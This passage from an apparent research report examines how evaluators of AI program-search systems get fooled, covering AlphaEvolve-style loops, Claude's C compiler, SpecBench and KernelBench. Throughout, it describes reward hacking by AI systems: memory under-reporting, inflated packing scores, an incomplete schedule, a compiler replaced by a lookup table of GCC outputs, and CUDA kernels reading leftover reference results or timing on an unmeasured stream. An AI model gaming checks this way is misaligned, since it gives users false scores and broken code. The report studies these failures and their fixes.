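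Interval arithmetic closes this loophole by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For x between 0 and 0.1, 10πx lies between 0 and π, so its sine lies between 0 and 1 and f lies between −1 and 0. The evaluator cannot confirm that f is never negative, so it rejects the function.

The method can also reject good functions. The function x² − x + 0.3 is never below 0.05, but a simple interval calculation over the full range of x from 0 to 1 treats x² and x as independent and gives bounds of −0.7 and 1.3, so the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator instead divides that range into 25 equal pieces and checks each one, every lower bound is positive and the function passes. An interval check's only errors are wrongful rejections, which do less harm in a search than wrongful acceptances, and more computation reduces them.

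Tao recommends interval arithmetic or exact arithmetic, and worst-case scores wherever a measurement is uncertain. The team used this kind of scoring for the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator worked out the largest sofa that could follow it. If the evaluator had checked the sofa only at separate moments, parts of it could have cut through the wall between checks, so it counted only the parts it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. In a three-dimensional version, the team estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81. The guaranteed volume was still larger than the team's estimates for the two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

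Bérczi had a similar problem with the networks. Early evaluators compared networks by a hash, a short code computed from each one. This is fast, but two different networks can have the same hash, so a program could match the hash without rebuilding the network. Bérczi replaced the hashes with exact comparisons, shuffled the labels of the points five times for each case, and counted only the worst of the five results. He also added failed cases to later rounds. The final program for one class of networks rebuilt all 1,420 test cases, and the one for another class rebuilt all 896. These results support a conjecture about the two classes but do not prove it. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a computer-checked proof for one of their own constructions.

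### Caches, schedules and unreported memory

Computer systems researchers have adopted the same loop to design rules for scheduling jobs, moving data and managing memory. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran three open-source systems on ten such problems. One of them, OpenEvolve, reimplements AlphaEvolve. The systems matched or beat the best published design on most of the problems, usually within a few hours and for less than $30. In one case, the new code balanced the load on a set of processors as well as the existing code and ran 13 times faster.

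Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems suit this kind of search because a simulator can score candidates using few resources and correctness is easy to check, for instance by confirming that a scheduler has scheduled every task. They also warn that the solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators" and recommend testing on diverse workloads. Caching illustrates why. A cache is a small, fast store, and an eviction rule determines what to remove when it fills up. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) tested 17 established rules on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and no rule was the best on even half of them. A search scored on a single recording would probably produce a rule that suits that recording. This may be what the owner of one system wants, but it is a poor result for someone who asked for a general rule.

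Dwivedula and colleagues tried an ordinary evolutionary loop before presenting their own system, Vulcan. The loop had Claude Opus 4.5 write complete eviction rules for a cache simulator, and it produced 50 rules, scored on ten recordings. Each rule had to report how much memory it used to track each stored object, and the simulator subtracted that amount from the available space. The rules under-reported this memory, some of them reporting 16 bytes while using up to 40, so their caches held more than they should have. The evaluator measured a 3% to 5.1% improvement over evicting the oldest object, but part of that gain came from the unreported memory. The paper doesn't separate out that part, and elsewhere it reports a gain of 1.2% to 13.66% for the best rule after repairs by hand.

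A stronger set-up, in which the Claude Code agent could explore the simulator and run the evaluator itself, scored higher and did not use this loophole. But several of its rules overwrote data that they were only supposed to read. One also had a serious memory bug in the code for deleting a particular object. The evaluator missed the bug because it only called the rules to choose an object to evict.

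Vulcan addresses this by limiting what the model can write. The model supplies a short function that ranks the stored objects, and trusted code written by people does all the record-keeping. The function must be in a small language with no pointers, memory allocation or unlimited loops, so it cannot corrupt memory or run forever. When the team restricted the model further, letting it choose only among eight objects that a standard rule had already picked out, it gained almost nothing over that rule. With Vulcan's interface, the evolved rules cut cache misses by up to half on some workloads. Prophet lost correct repairs when Long and Rinard widened its range of edits, and Vulcan uses the same effect in reverse by removing whole classes of bad programs before the evaluator runs. The evaluator still has to test whether a safe rule performs well.

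### A second agent that removes suspect programs

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, which adds a reviewer and leaves the evaluator unchanged. After a program gets its score, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars any program the reviewer flags from becoming a parent, so later generations cannot inherit its exploits.

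The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known packings reach about 2.636. Without the reviewer, runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex recorded scores above ten billion. When the reviewer was added, it flagged 7.8% of that model's programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models exploit evaluators more, though two models are limited evidence.

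The reviewer did not lead to better packings. In the runs without it, the researchers discarded every score above 3 afterwards, and the best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as the best with the reviewer. There were only two runs of each kind. The cut-off at 3 excludes no valid packing because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. A false score of 2.7 would still pass the cut-off, and most problems have no such convenient limit. For this problem, the evaluator could also have easily checked that the circles fit and do not overlap. The circle-packing evaluator in a later study checked its programs' output, and an audit of 120 runs found no exploits.

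### Evolution against repeated sampling

That later study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), examined how much the evolutionary procedure adds. The simplest alternative is to have the model write many programs from the problem description alone, run them all through the same evaluator and keep the best. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, so each new program uses more tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for use. With GPT-5 mini, an evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, almost six times as many on average as an independent one.

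Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five problems, giving each side the same number of tokens. Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, and where editing a good program kept improving the result. The margins also depended on the model. On a data-transfer problem, evolution beat sampling by at most 5% with GPT-5 mini but by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The token limit also favoured sampling, since the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped.

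The largest apparent win for evolution came from an exploit. On a problem from a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues had built, one system's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions it was given. The evaluator did not check for the other 297. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02. Selection had spread the exploit, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. The scores that Cheng and colleagues published for this problem are in the range of complete schedules, so they probably did not depend on the same flaw.

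Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, added a third method, in which the model revises its own program after seeing its test results and starts over every six attempts. They used 40 programming contest problems that have no known best solution, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 600,000 tokens for each, and scored the chosen programs on hidden tests. They adapted ShinkaEvolve, another open-source evolutionary system, for the comparison.

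| Method | What the model sees besides the problem | Programs tried per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Nothing | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | A parent program and others from the archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| Repeated revision | Its best and latest programs, with their test results | 54 | 1,560 |

Repeated revision clearly beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's prompts were so long that it could try only 27 programs, but this doesn't fully explain its lower score. In an earlier batch, with twice the tokens, it tried more programs than a revision method on the original budget and still scored lower. OpenEvolve also finished about 200 points behind repeated revision. The lead over independent sampling is less certain, because Xu and colleagues did not find a clear difference when they analyzed two other sets of problems separately.

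Neither study tested AlphaEvolve itself, whose runs on hard mathematical problems can be much longer, but their results suggest that much of the benefit comes from showing the model how its last program did. Xu and colleagues tested this by cutting the feedback to a total score and the number of tests on which the program gave a valid answer. When a program failed some of the visible tests, the model's next attempt fixed it completely 36% of the time with this reduced feedback, compared with 52% when the model saw each test's result and any error messages. The final scores fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance.

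## Claude's C Compiler: what 99% on the test suites left out

AI agents can also search for programs much larger than a patch or a scheduling rule. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The agents worked without internet access for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, the standard open-source C compiler.

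Each agent had its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small file that the others could see, worked on the task, merged its changes with theirs and then started another. No agent was in charge. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that the agents usually chose the "next most obvious" problem. He put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that made problems obvious.

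### Steering the agents with tests

Carlini wanted the tests to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler. When he noticed the agents making one kind of mistake, he designed new tests for it. Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks on new changes to prevent this.

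The tests also had to account for the model's limited context. Everything a test prints goes into that context, so thousands of lines of output can crowd out the task. Carlini's tests printed a few lines at most and saved the details to a file, with the word ERROR on the same line as the reason so that the agent could search for it. Agents would also spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something.

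An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so passing the suites alone was weak evidence that a compiler was useful. Once Opus 4.6's compiler passed 99% of the tests, Carlini gave each agent a different small open-source project to compile, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

### GCC as a reference program

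This way of dividing the work failed on the Linux kernel. When a suite had hundreds of failing tests, each of the 16 agents could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel is a single task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini's solution was to use GCC as a reference program, meaning an existing program whose results the evaluator treats as correct:

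1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, the script recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, to narrow down the fault.
4. Some files work separately but fail together, so a further search looks for such pairs.

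A standard configuration of this kernel has 2,844 C files, according to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler. If one file were faulty and the script halved the suspects with each build, it would find that file in at most 12 builds. Because the files were selected at random, the agents worked on different ones and found different bugs. The continuous score for touching cylinders helped AlphaEvolve in a similar way.

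A reference program also makes it unnecessary to write down the expected answers. For each input x, the evaluator only has to check that

C(x) = R(x),

where C is the candidate and R is the reference. It can do this for as many inputs as someone can collect or generate. The obvious drawback is that R must already exist, which is rarely true of new software. The evaluator also inherits any errors in R, and it compares the two programs only on the inputs it receives. GCC can recognise C code that breaks the rules of the language, but the kernel's source files are all code that GCC accepts, so the kernel build never used this ability.

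Without an independent reference, a compiler's output can be consistent and still be wrong. In *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026), one Claude agent wrote a small operating system together with the compiler and other tools that build it. In one check, the compiler compiled its own source code, and the resulting compiler compiled the same source again. The check passed only if the two results were identical, byte for byte. This is a demanding test because a compiler is a large program, but a consistent mistake can pass it. A faulty multiplication once gave wrong positions in arrays, but programs used the same wrong positions to write data and to read it back, so the errors cancelled out. The fault appeared only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written.

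Of the 113 defects in that system, 45 produced no error message. In one, the compiler confused the letter b with the backspace character, so "build" typed at the keyboard came out as "uild". A test caught this by comparing the screen with the expected text, but a test that checked only for crashes would have missed it. Monperrus counted another 12 defects in the agent's evaluators. The worst caused a test to report success after a failure. GenProg's set-up for PHP could do the same.

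### What Lattner found in the code

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, read the source code of Claude's compiler and its history. Lattner (2026), *The Claude C Compiler*, describes a competent textbook implementation, the kind that a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had worked towards passing tests instead of building general solutions. For example, the optimiser reread the text of the generated assembly code, whereas compilers normally use a structured representation of the program. The parser, which analyses the code being compiled, seemed to recover poorly from errors.

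Lattner was most concerned about header files, which tell a compiler what functions the system provides. The compiler appeared to skip the system's own headers, which are messy, and to have built-in replacements for whatever its tests needed. He concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

In the first public bug report, a program that prints a greeting, from the project's own instructions, failed to compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. This seemed to support him, but the error message reproduced on harshanu.space points to line 34 of the system's stdio.h, which includes a second header that the compiler could not find. The compiler had therefore read at least one system header, and the immediate fault was that it looked for the next one in the wrong places. The agents' tests presumably ran on a machine where this did not matter.

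Tests of a program's output also don't measure its speed. harshanu.space built SQLite with GCC and with Claude's compiler, then ran the same 42 database operations on each version. Both gave correct results, but GCC's version, built without optimisations, took 10.3 seconds, while the version from Claude's compiler took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long. The average is misleading, because a single query that repeatedly searched one table for values from another accounted for about 98% of that time, and some simple operations were less than twice as slow. Still, a database with even one query like that would be useless to many customers.

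Claude's compiler produced an identical file whether or not it was asked to optimise. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, found code in the compiler for a standard optimisation that removes repeated calculations, but in a few small tests the machine code still contained them. Optimisations are supposed to leave a program's output unchanged, so a test that compares only outputs cannot show whether the compiler has performed one.

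Even the kernel build depended on the set-up. In harshanu.space's test, the compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, reported more than 40,000 errors. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's linker and its assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code. The later test seems to have used the compiler's own assembler for the C files, which may be why the linking failed.

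### Programs that should not compile

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests, also tested the finished compiler on its own C tests. The compiler passed 45 of the 46 visible tests (97.8%) and 249 of the 299 hidden ones (83.3%). This gap of 14.5 percentage points was small for the task. Agents that wrote a compiler within the benchmark had a median gap of 55 points, and one of them produced a lookup table that failed every hidden test.

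Most of the failures had the same cause: the compiler accepted programs that break the rules of C. One of them was

`int main() { break; return 0; }`

The `break` statement exits a loop or a `switch`, and this program contains neither. GCC reports an error, but Claude's compiler translated the program without reporting one. It also accepted two variables with the same name in the same scope, and a call that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. Compilers report such errors because the programmer has usually made a mistake.

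GCC's torture suite has more than 900 programs and checks that correct programs give correct results. The compiler's own tests were similar. *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the README Anthropic published with the code, describes each test as a C program with its expected output and exit code. The test script compiles and runs the program, then compares the results with the expected ones. The README lists no way to mark a program as one that should fail to compile.

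Three hypothetical compilers illustrate what happens if every test is a valid program:

| Compiler | Valid programs | `break` outside a loop | Score on a suite of valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the rules correctly | Compiles them all | Reports an error | 100% |
| Does not check the rules | Compiles them all | Compiles it | 100% |
| Checks the rules too strictly | Rejects a few | Reports an error | Below 100% |

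The first two compilers get the same score however many valid programs the suite contains. The third loses points, so an agent that tries to add the checks and gets one slightly wrong scores lower than an agent that never tries. One test that expected an error for a misplaced `break` would distinguish the first two on that rule.

Shape of Code had reported the same weakness in February and pointed to a free collection of tests for the 80 sections of the C standard that set such rules. The review blamed the model's training data, because published source code has usually compiled successfully and so contains few of these errors. This is probably only part of the explanation. Lattner notes that the training data also included the source code of GCC and LLVM, and both compilers make these checks. The agents spent two weeks fixing test failures, so they would probably have added many of the checks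 if tests had required them. Running the agents again with such tests would show whether this is true.

The 14.5-point gap should be interpreted with care because 150 of the 299 "hidden" tests were not hidden from the agents. They come from GCC's torture suite, which the agents had used during development. Of the other tests, 88 combine several features of C and 61 are invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues report that the compiler passes the whole torture suite and passed more than 97% of their combined tests on valid programs. If that rate holds for all 238 valid programs, the gap can be estimated for other selections of the hidden tests.

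| Hidden tests included | Pass rate | Gap from the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 299 | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Without the 150 from GCC's suite | about 66% | about 31 points |
| Without the 61 invalid programs | 97% to 100% | about zero |

The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on the mix of tests. The figures also imply that the compiler failed at least 43 of the 61 tests with invalid programs, which is more informative than the gap.

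The agents had never seen the 46 "visible" tests either, since Carlini's project did not use SpecBench, so the compiler's 97.8% score on them is evidence that it handles ordinary C outside the suites it was developed on. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, a label they also apply to unintended failures. Their results contain no evidence that the agents left out the checks in order to score higher.

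They also write that the compiler was developed under "continuous human supervision" and conclude that the problem is not limited to autonomous agents. Carlini, however, describes agents working "without active human intervention". According to Anthropic's README, a human wrote test cases but never worked with Claude interactively to debug the code or comment on its quality. Given these first-hand accounts, the project is poor evidence about closely supervised programming. The human influence came mainly through the tests, which is where the omission was.

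The sources also give different sizes for the compiler. Carlini gives 100,000 lines, and Zhao and colleagues give 186,000. Shape of Code reports 106,000 lines in 351 files, with an average of 531 lines per file, but 351 files of that average length would total about 186,000 lines, so the 106,000 is probably a mistake. Later work may explain part of the difference from Carlini's figure, since his post describes the assembler and linker as unfinished and the README lists both as complete.

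### Eleven repairs

John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah had built two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that test compilers by generating random C programs. The tools are meant especially to find miscompilations, in which a compiler accepts a valid program and silently translates it into one that does the wrong thing. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, explains that the generated programs avoid undefined behaviour, for which the C standard allows any result, because otherwise two compilers could disagree and both be right. YARPGen had already found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler.

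YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, but Csmith needs a reference for comparison, such as a second compiler or the same compiler with optimisations turned off. According to a bug report on the project's GitHub page, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. These programs were valid, so this weakness was separate from the missing error checks.

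Regehr (2026) wanted to know how extensive the problem was. He ran YARPGen until it found a miscompilation, and a second tool reduced the program to a few lines that still triggered it. He gave those lines to OpenAI's Codex agent and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. Codex had GCC and LLVM as references but no other guidance. After each fix, Regehr ran YARPGen again.

One of the shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the result without the remainder. It should print 1,119,164,001, but it did not when compiled with Claude's compiler. The cause was probably an optimisation that Codex later corrected, which assumed that certain unsigned 32-bit numbers would also fit into the signed 32-bit range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. Ten of the 11 bugs that Codex fixed concerned the size or sign of whole numbers. Regehr describes them as mostly the mistakes of someone who had not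 read the C standard carefully, and says that a serious compiler would not contain them.

After the 11 fixes, YARPGen generated about 200,000 programs overnight without finding another miscompilation. Regehr then ran Csmith overnight, also with about 200,000 programs, and it found none either.

The Csmith result is the stronger evidence. All 11 fixes came from YARPGen's programs, so Csmith served as a hidden test, and before the fixes the compiler had failed on about one Csmith program in seven. If Codex had just added a special case for each shortened program, the compiler would still have failed on new ones. The formula for random hidden tests gives a rough limit on the remaining failure rate. A compiler that failed on one Csmith program in 67,000 would have only about a 5% chance of passing 200,000 independent programs, so the true rate for such programs is probably lower than that.

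The compiler already passed 99% of the old tests, so few failures remained for an agent to work on. YARPGen supplied new failures, each small enough to diagnose, and Codex used them to fix errors that the earlier tests had missed. A different agent had written the compiler, so the improvement cannot be credited to the tests alone. GenProg had stopped producing patches when given a stronger suite because it could not express the right ones, whereas Codex could write the fixes once it had programs that exposed the bugs.

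Regehr stresses that this outcome was far from certain. The compiler could have been so specialised for its original tests that its design could not handle C more generally, and no short list of fixes would have helped. The released compiler did fail outside its test suites, as Lattner said, but its design was sound enough to repair for the kinds of program that the two generators produce.

Regehr's part was small but necessary. One of the shortened programs contained undefined behaviour, so it had no correct output and there was no compiler bug to fix. Codex tried to fix the compiler anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and discarded that work, but he did not review the quality of the other fixes.

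*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Axon, another compiler written by an agent. Its developers had tuned it on a small set of benchmark programs. Axon discards any optimisation that lacks a valid proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Most of the random tests exposed either a defect or a discarded optimisation, but an agent fixed all of these problems with a small number of repairs. In the tests of Axon's processor model, for example, the agent had to show that each repair worked on both the batch of random tests that had exposed the fault and a new batch. Rinard inspected the repairs and concluded that the original agent had made isolated mistakes rather than fitting the compiler to its benchmarks.

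Like the original suites, Csmith and YARPGen do not test whether a compiler rejects invalid code, because they generate only valid programs. None of the 11 fixes Regehr lists added a check for invalid code, so his repaired compiler probably still accepts a `break` outside a loop, even after compiling some 400,000 random programs without a miscompilation. He expected that it also contained more basic bugs in C features that the generators do not use.

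## SpecBench and KernelBench: hidden tests set against visible ones

SpecBench, which appeared in May 2026, includes Claude's compiler as a side case. Zhao and colleagues designed the benchmark around 30 systems that agents build from scratch. The smallest is a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. The others include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator and a SQL database.

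For each system, the agent gets a written specification, starter files with empty functions, and a visible suite of 59 tests on average. It writes code, runs the tests and revises, up to a fixed number of steps. It never sees the hidden suite, which averages 93 tests. The benchmark measures the gap, which is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

### Single features and combinations

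Each visible test checks one feature. In the database task, one test selects rows, another joins two tables and a third groups the results. A hidden test might do all three in one query. According to the specification the agent receives, people will use the features together, so the hidden tests are meant to add no new requirements. The reference solution passes both suites.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Fifteen features need 15 single-feature tests, but they form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. An agent can therefore pass every visible test before it has tried most of the combinations.

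The C compiler task departs from this design because about a fifth of its hidden tests are invalid programs like those that Claude's compiler accepted, and failures on these are unrelated to combining features.

### What each search strategy keeps

Zhao and colleagues separated the agent that writes the code from an outer loop that decides which version the agent should work on next. They tested three outer loops with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they ran with models from DeepSeek, Qwen and others.

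| Strategy | How it searches | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One chain of revisions | The latest version, even if an earlier one scored higher |
| Autoresearch | One chain of revisions | The version with the best visible score so far |
| AIDE | A tree with several branches | Every version, but it builds on the one with the best visible score |

Autoresearch follows Karpathy's loop. AIDE adds a branch by drafting a new approach, debugging a program that fails, or improving one that works. The agent sees the versions that led to the one it is editing, but not those on other branches. AIDE could explore several designs with this tree, but Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that the search can narrow quickly in a pared-down version of AIDE. In the run they plotted, nearly every program descended from a single draft.

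Both papers come from Weco AI, which develops AIDE and so has an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The results for AIDE were mixed. Codex got its best hidden scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three.

### Larger programs and weaker models

Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished the models. The hidden scores differed widely, partly because of the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the operating system kernel.

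The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some short tasks have features that interact awkwardly, and some long ones divide neatly into parts. The extremes also depend on how many hidden tests a task has. The database task has only 11, so one test moves its gap by 9 points. Still, the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000, a difference that is hard to explain by small suites alone.

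Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though none reached zero. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a crude guide to programming ability. However the models are ranked, a company that switched to a cheaper model with a larger gap would see nearly the same visible score, and would learn from its users that the code worked less well.

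A small gap can also mean that a program fails both suites. On the C compiler task, some runs had a gap of zero because the compiler did not work at all. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the hidden score.

### Longer search

An agent might start with a brittle program and repair its design later, in which case a longer search would close the gap. Zhao and colleagues checked this by measuring the gap at every step. They tracked the average of the middle half of the runs, as a typical value, and the 90th percentile.

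Neither fell to zero. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code started fairly small and grew in the later steps. It also grew under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The worst cases lasted through the whole search and often became more severe.

The gap can grow even as the program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 100% while the hidden score rises from 50% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40. The extra steps mostly failed to raise the hidden score as fast as the visible one. Each step gives the agent another chance to fix the design or to patch a single failing test, and the visible suite scores both the same way.

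### A compiler that was a lookup table

In one run of the C compiler task, Codex wrote the code and AIDE chose the versions. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their output in a table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" hashed the source code it received, looked up the hash in the table, and produced a program that printed the stored output.

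| Version | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 48.5% |

AIDE selected the table, as its rule required. The last column shows that the table would still have won by half a point even if AIDE had ranked the versions by the average of their visible and hidden scores. Ranking by the hidden score alone would have kept the compiler, but the agent would then have received feedback from the hidden tests at every step, so they would no longer have been effectively hidden.

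The loop could defend against this kind of exploit more easily by renaming the variables in each test program before every run. The hash would change, so the table lookup would fail, but the expected output would stay the same, so a working compiler would still pass.

In a later search on other tasks, Srikanth and colleagues separated the two roles. The agent saw only a public score while it worked, and the outer loop used a private score to decide whether to keep it.

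### A database whose features did not work together

The database example involves no trick. Here is an illustrative query that lists the departments with more than five employees:

`SELECT d.name, COUNT(*) FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept = d.id GROUP BY d.name HAVING COUNT(*) > 5`

A database query may join two tables, group the rows by a column from the second, count each group and discard the small ones. Each step depends on the columns that earlier steps produced. In a program that Zhao and colleagues inspected, the agent had written a separate handler for each of these features, with no shared record of columns and table names, so the grouping code could not find a column that the join had brought in.

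Each handler worked on its own, so the program passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden ones. No number of additional single-feature tests would have exposed the fault.

This was the most common kind of failure in the benchmark. It resembles a familiar problem in large human teams, where each component passes its own tests but the assembled product fails. Human teams usually write integration tests to catch it.

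### Giving the agent combined tests

Zhao and colleagues also tried that remedy. They first gave agents a visible suite that included tests of combined features, then a fuller suite whose combined tests were about as hard as the hidden ones. They kept the hidden suite the same throughout.

When the visible suite included combinations, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that is capable of the task but lacks the feedback to guide it, but can backfire where the combinations are hard to get right. They suggest that the larger suite placed conflicting requirements on the compiler's code, whose parts depended closely on one another.

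The database result fits that account well, although the improvement amounts to roughly three of the 11 hidden tests. The compiler result is less certain because gaps on that task ranged from 0 to 99 points, so a few unlucky runs could produce an increase of 25. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score without improving the program, so the hidden pass rate is a better measure than the gap in an experiment like this.

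How an agent receives new tests may also matter. When Regehr used Codex to repair Claude's compiler, Codex got one short failing program at a time, though it also started from a compiler that already handled most of C.

### Speed as the score

Unlike a pass rate, speed has no upper limit in most benchmarks. The fastest possible program does no work, so an evaluator that fails to detect this will give an empty program its highest score.

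KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, scores GPU kernels on speed. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, comes with kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices. Each of KernelBench's 250 tasks has a reference program in PyTorch, and a model has to write a faster version in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for its processors. The evaluator runs both programs on random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance, and compares the times.

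In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing such kernels, and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, adding that evolutionary search with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

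The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes an exploit of this type. The reference program writes the correct answer into memory. The candidate then does nothing, and the evaluator reads the leftover answer from the same memory and accepts it as the candidate's output. Overwriting that memory before the candidate runs would prevent this. Other kernels did their work on a second stream, a separate queue of jobs on the processor, while the evaluator timed only the first.

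*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a follow-up that Sakana's researchers published in September 2025, showed kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers also released a stricter set of tests. Sakana should perhaps have looked more closely at its claim of a hundredfold improvement before announcing it, because specialists had tuned the library it was compared against for years.

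### Kernels inside real training runs

A kernel can compute the right answer and still be useless in practice. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the group behind SpecBench, put kernels that agents had optimised into programs that train whole neural networks. The agents saw only the speed of each kernel on its own. The study counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the kernel was faster on its own but did not speed up training, or if the training test failed.

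The researchers ran three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, on 43 KernelBench tasks, with 100 steps per run. By their definition, 73.8% of the optimisations were reward hacking. The figure was 46.8% in a similar comparison on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. In that comparison, the agents saw their scores on some of the test cases, while the researchers used the full set.

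The difference grew as the search went on. At step 10, the share of KernelBench tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. By step 100, the gap was 57.8 points. The researchers suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early and that later steps increasingly select kernels that do well only when tested on their own.

Some of these kernels plainly exploited the narrow test. The study mentions edits that switched off gradients, which a network needs to learn, and edits that worked only for a few input sizes. But the definition also counts some legitimate kernels as hacks. Suppose an operation takes up 1% of each training step, and an agent writes a correct kernel that is twice as fast. Training then takes 99.5% of the original time. If timings vary by 1% between runs, the measured training speed could easily come out below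 the original, and the kernel would count as a hack. The 73.8% is therefore better evidence that a kernel's speed in isolation predicts little about training speed than it is that agents cheat three times out of four.

Srikanth and colleagues used the same design in September 2026, with 38 pairings of a kernel and a network to train. The starting version of their agent hacked the reward in 21 pairings (55%). After an automated search rewrote the agent's code, it did so in 12 (32%), compared with 15 (39%) for Weco's production agent. The drop from 21 to 12 is fairly convincing, but the difference of three between the rewritten agent and the production agent is not. The search never scored the agent on kernels, and the researchers could not tell which of its changes had lowered the rate.

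### Asking the agent to check itself

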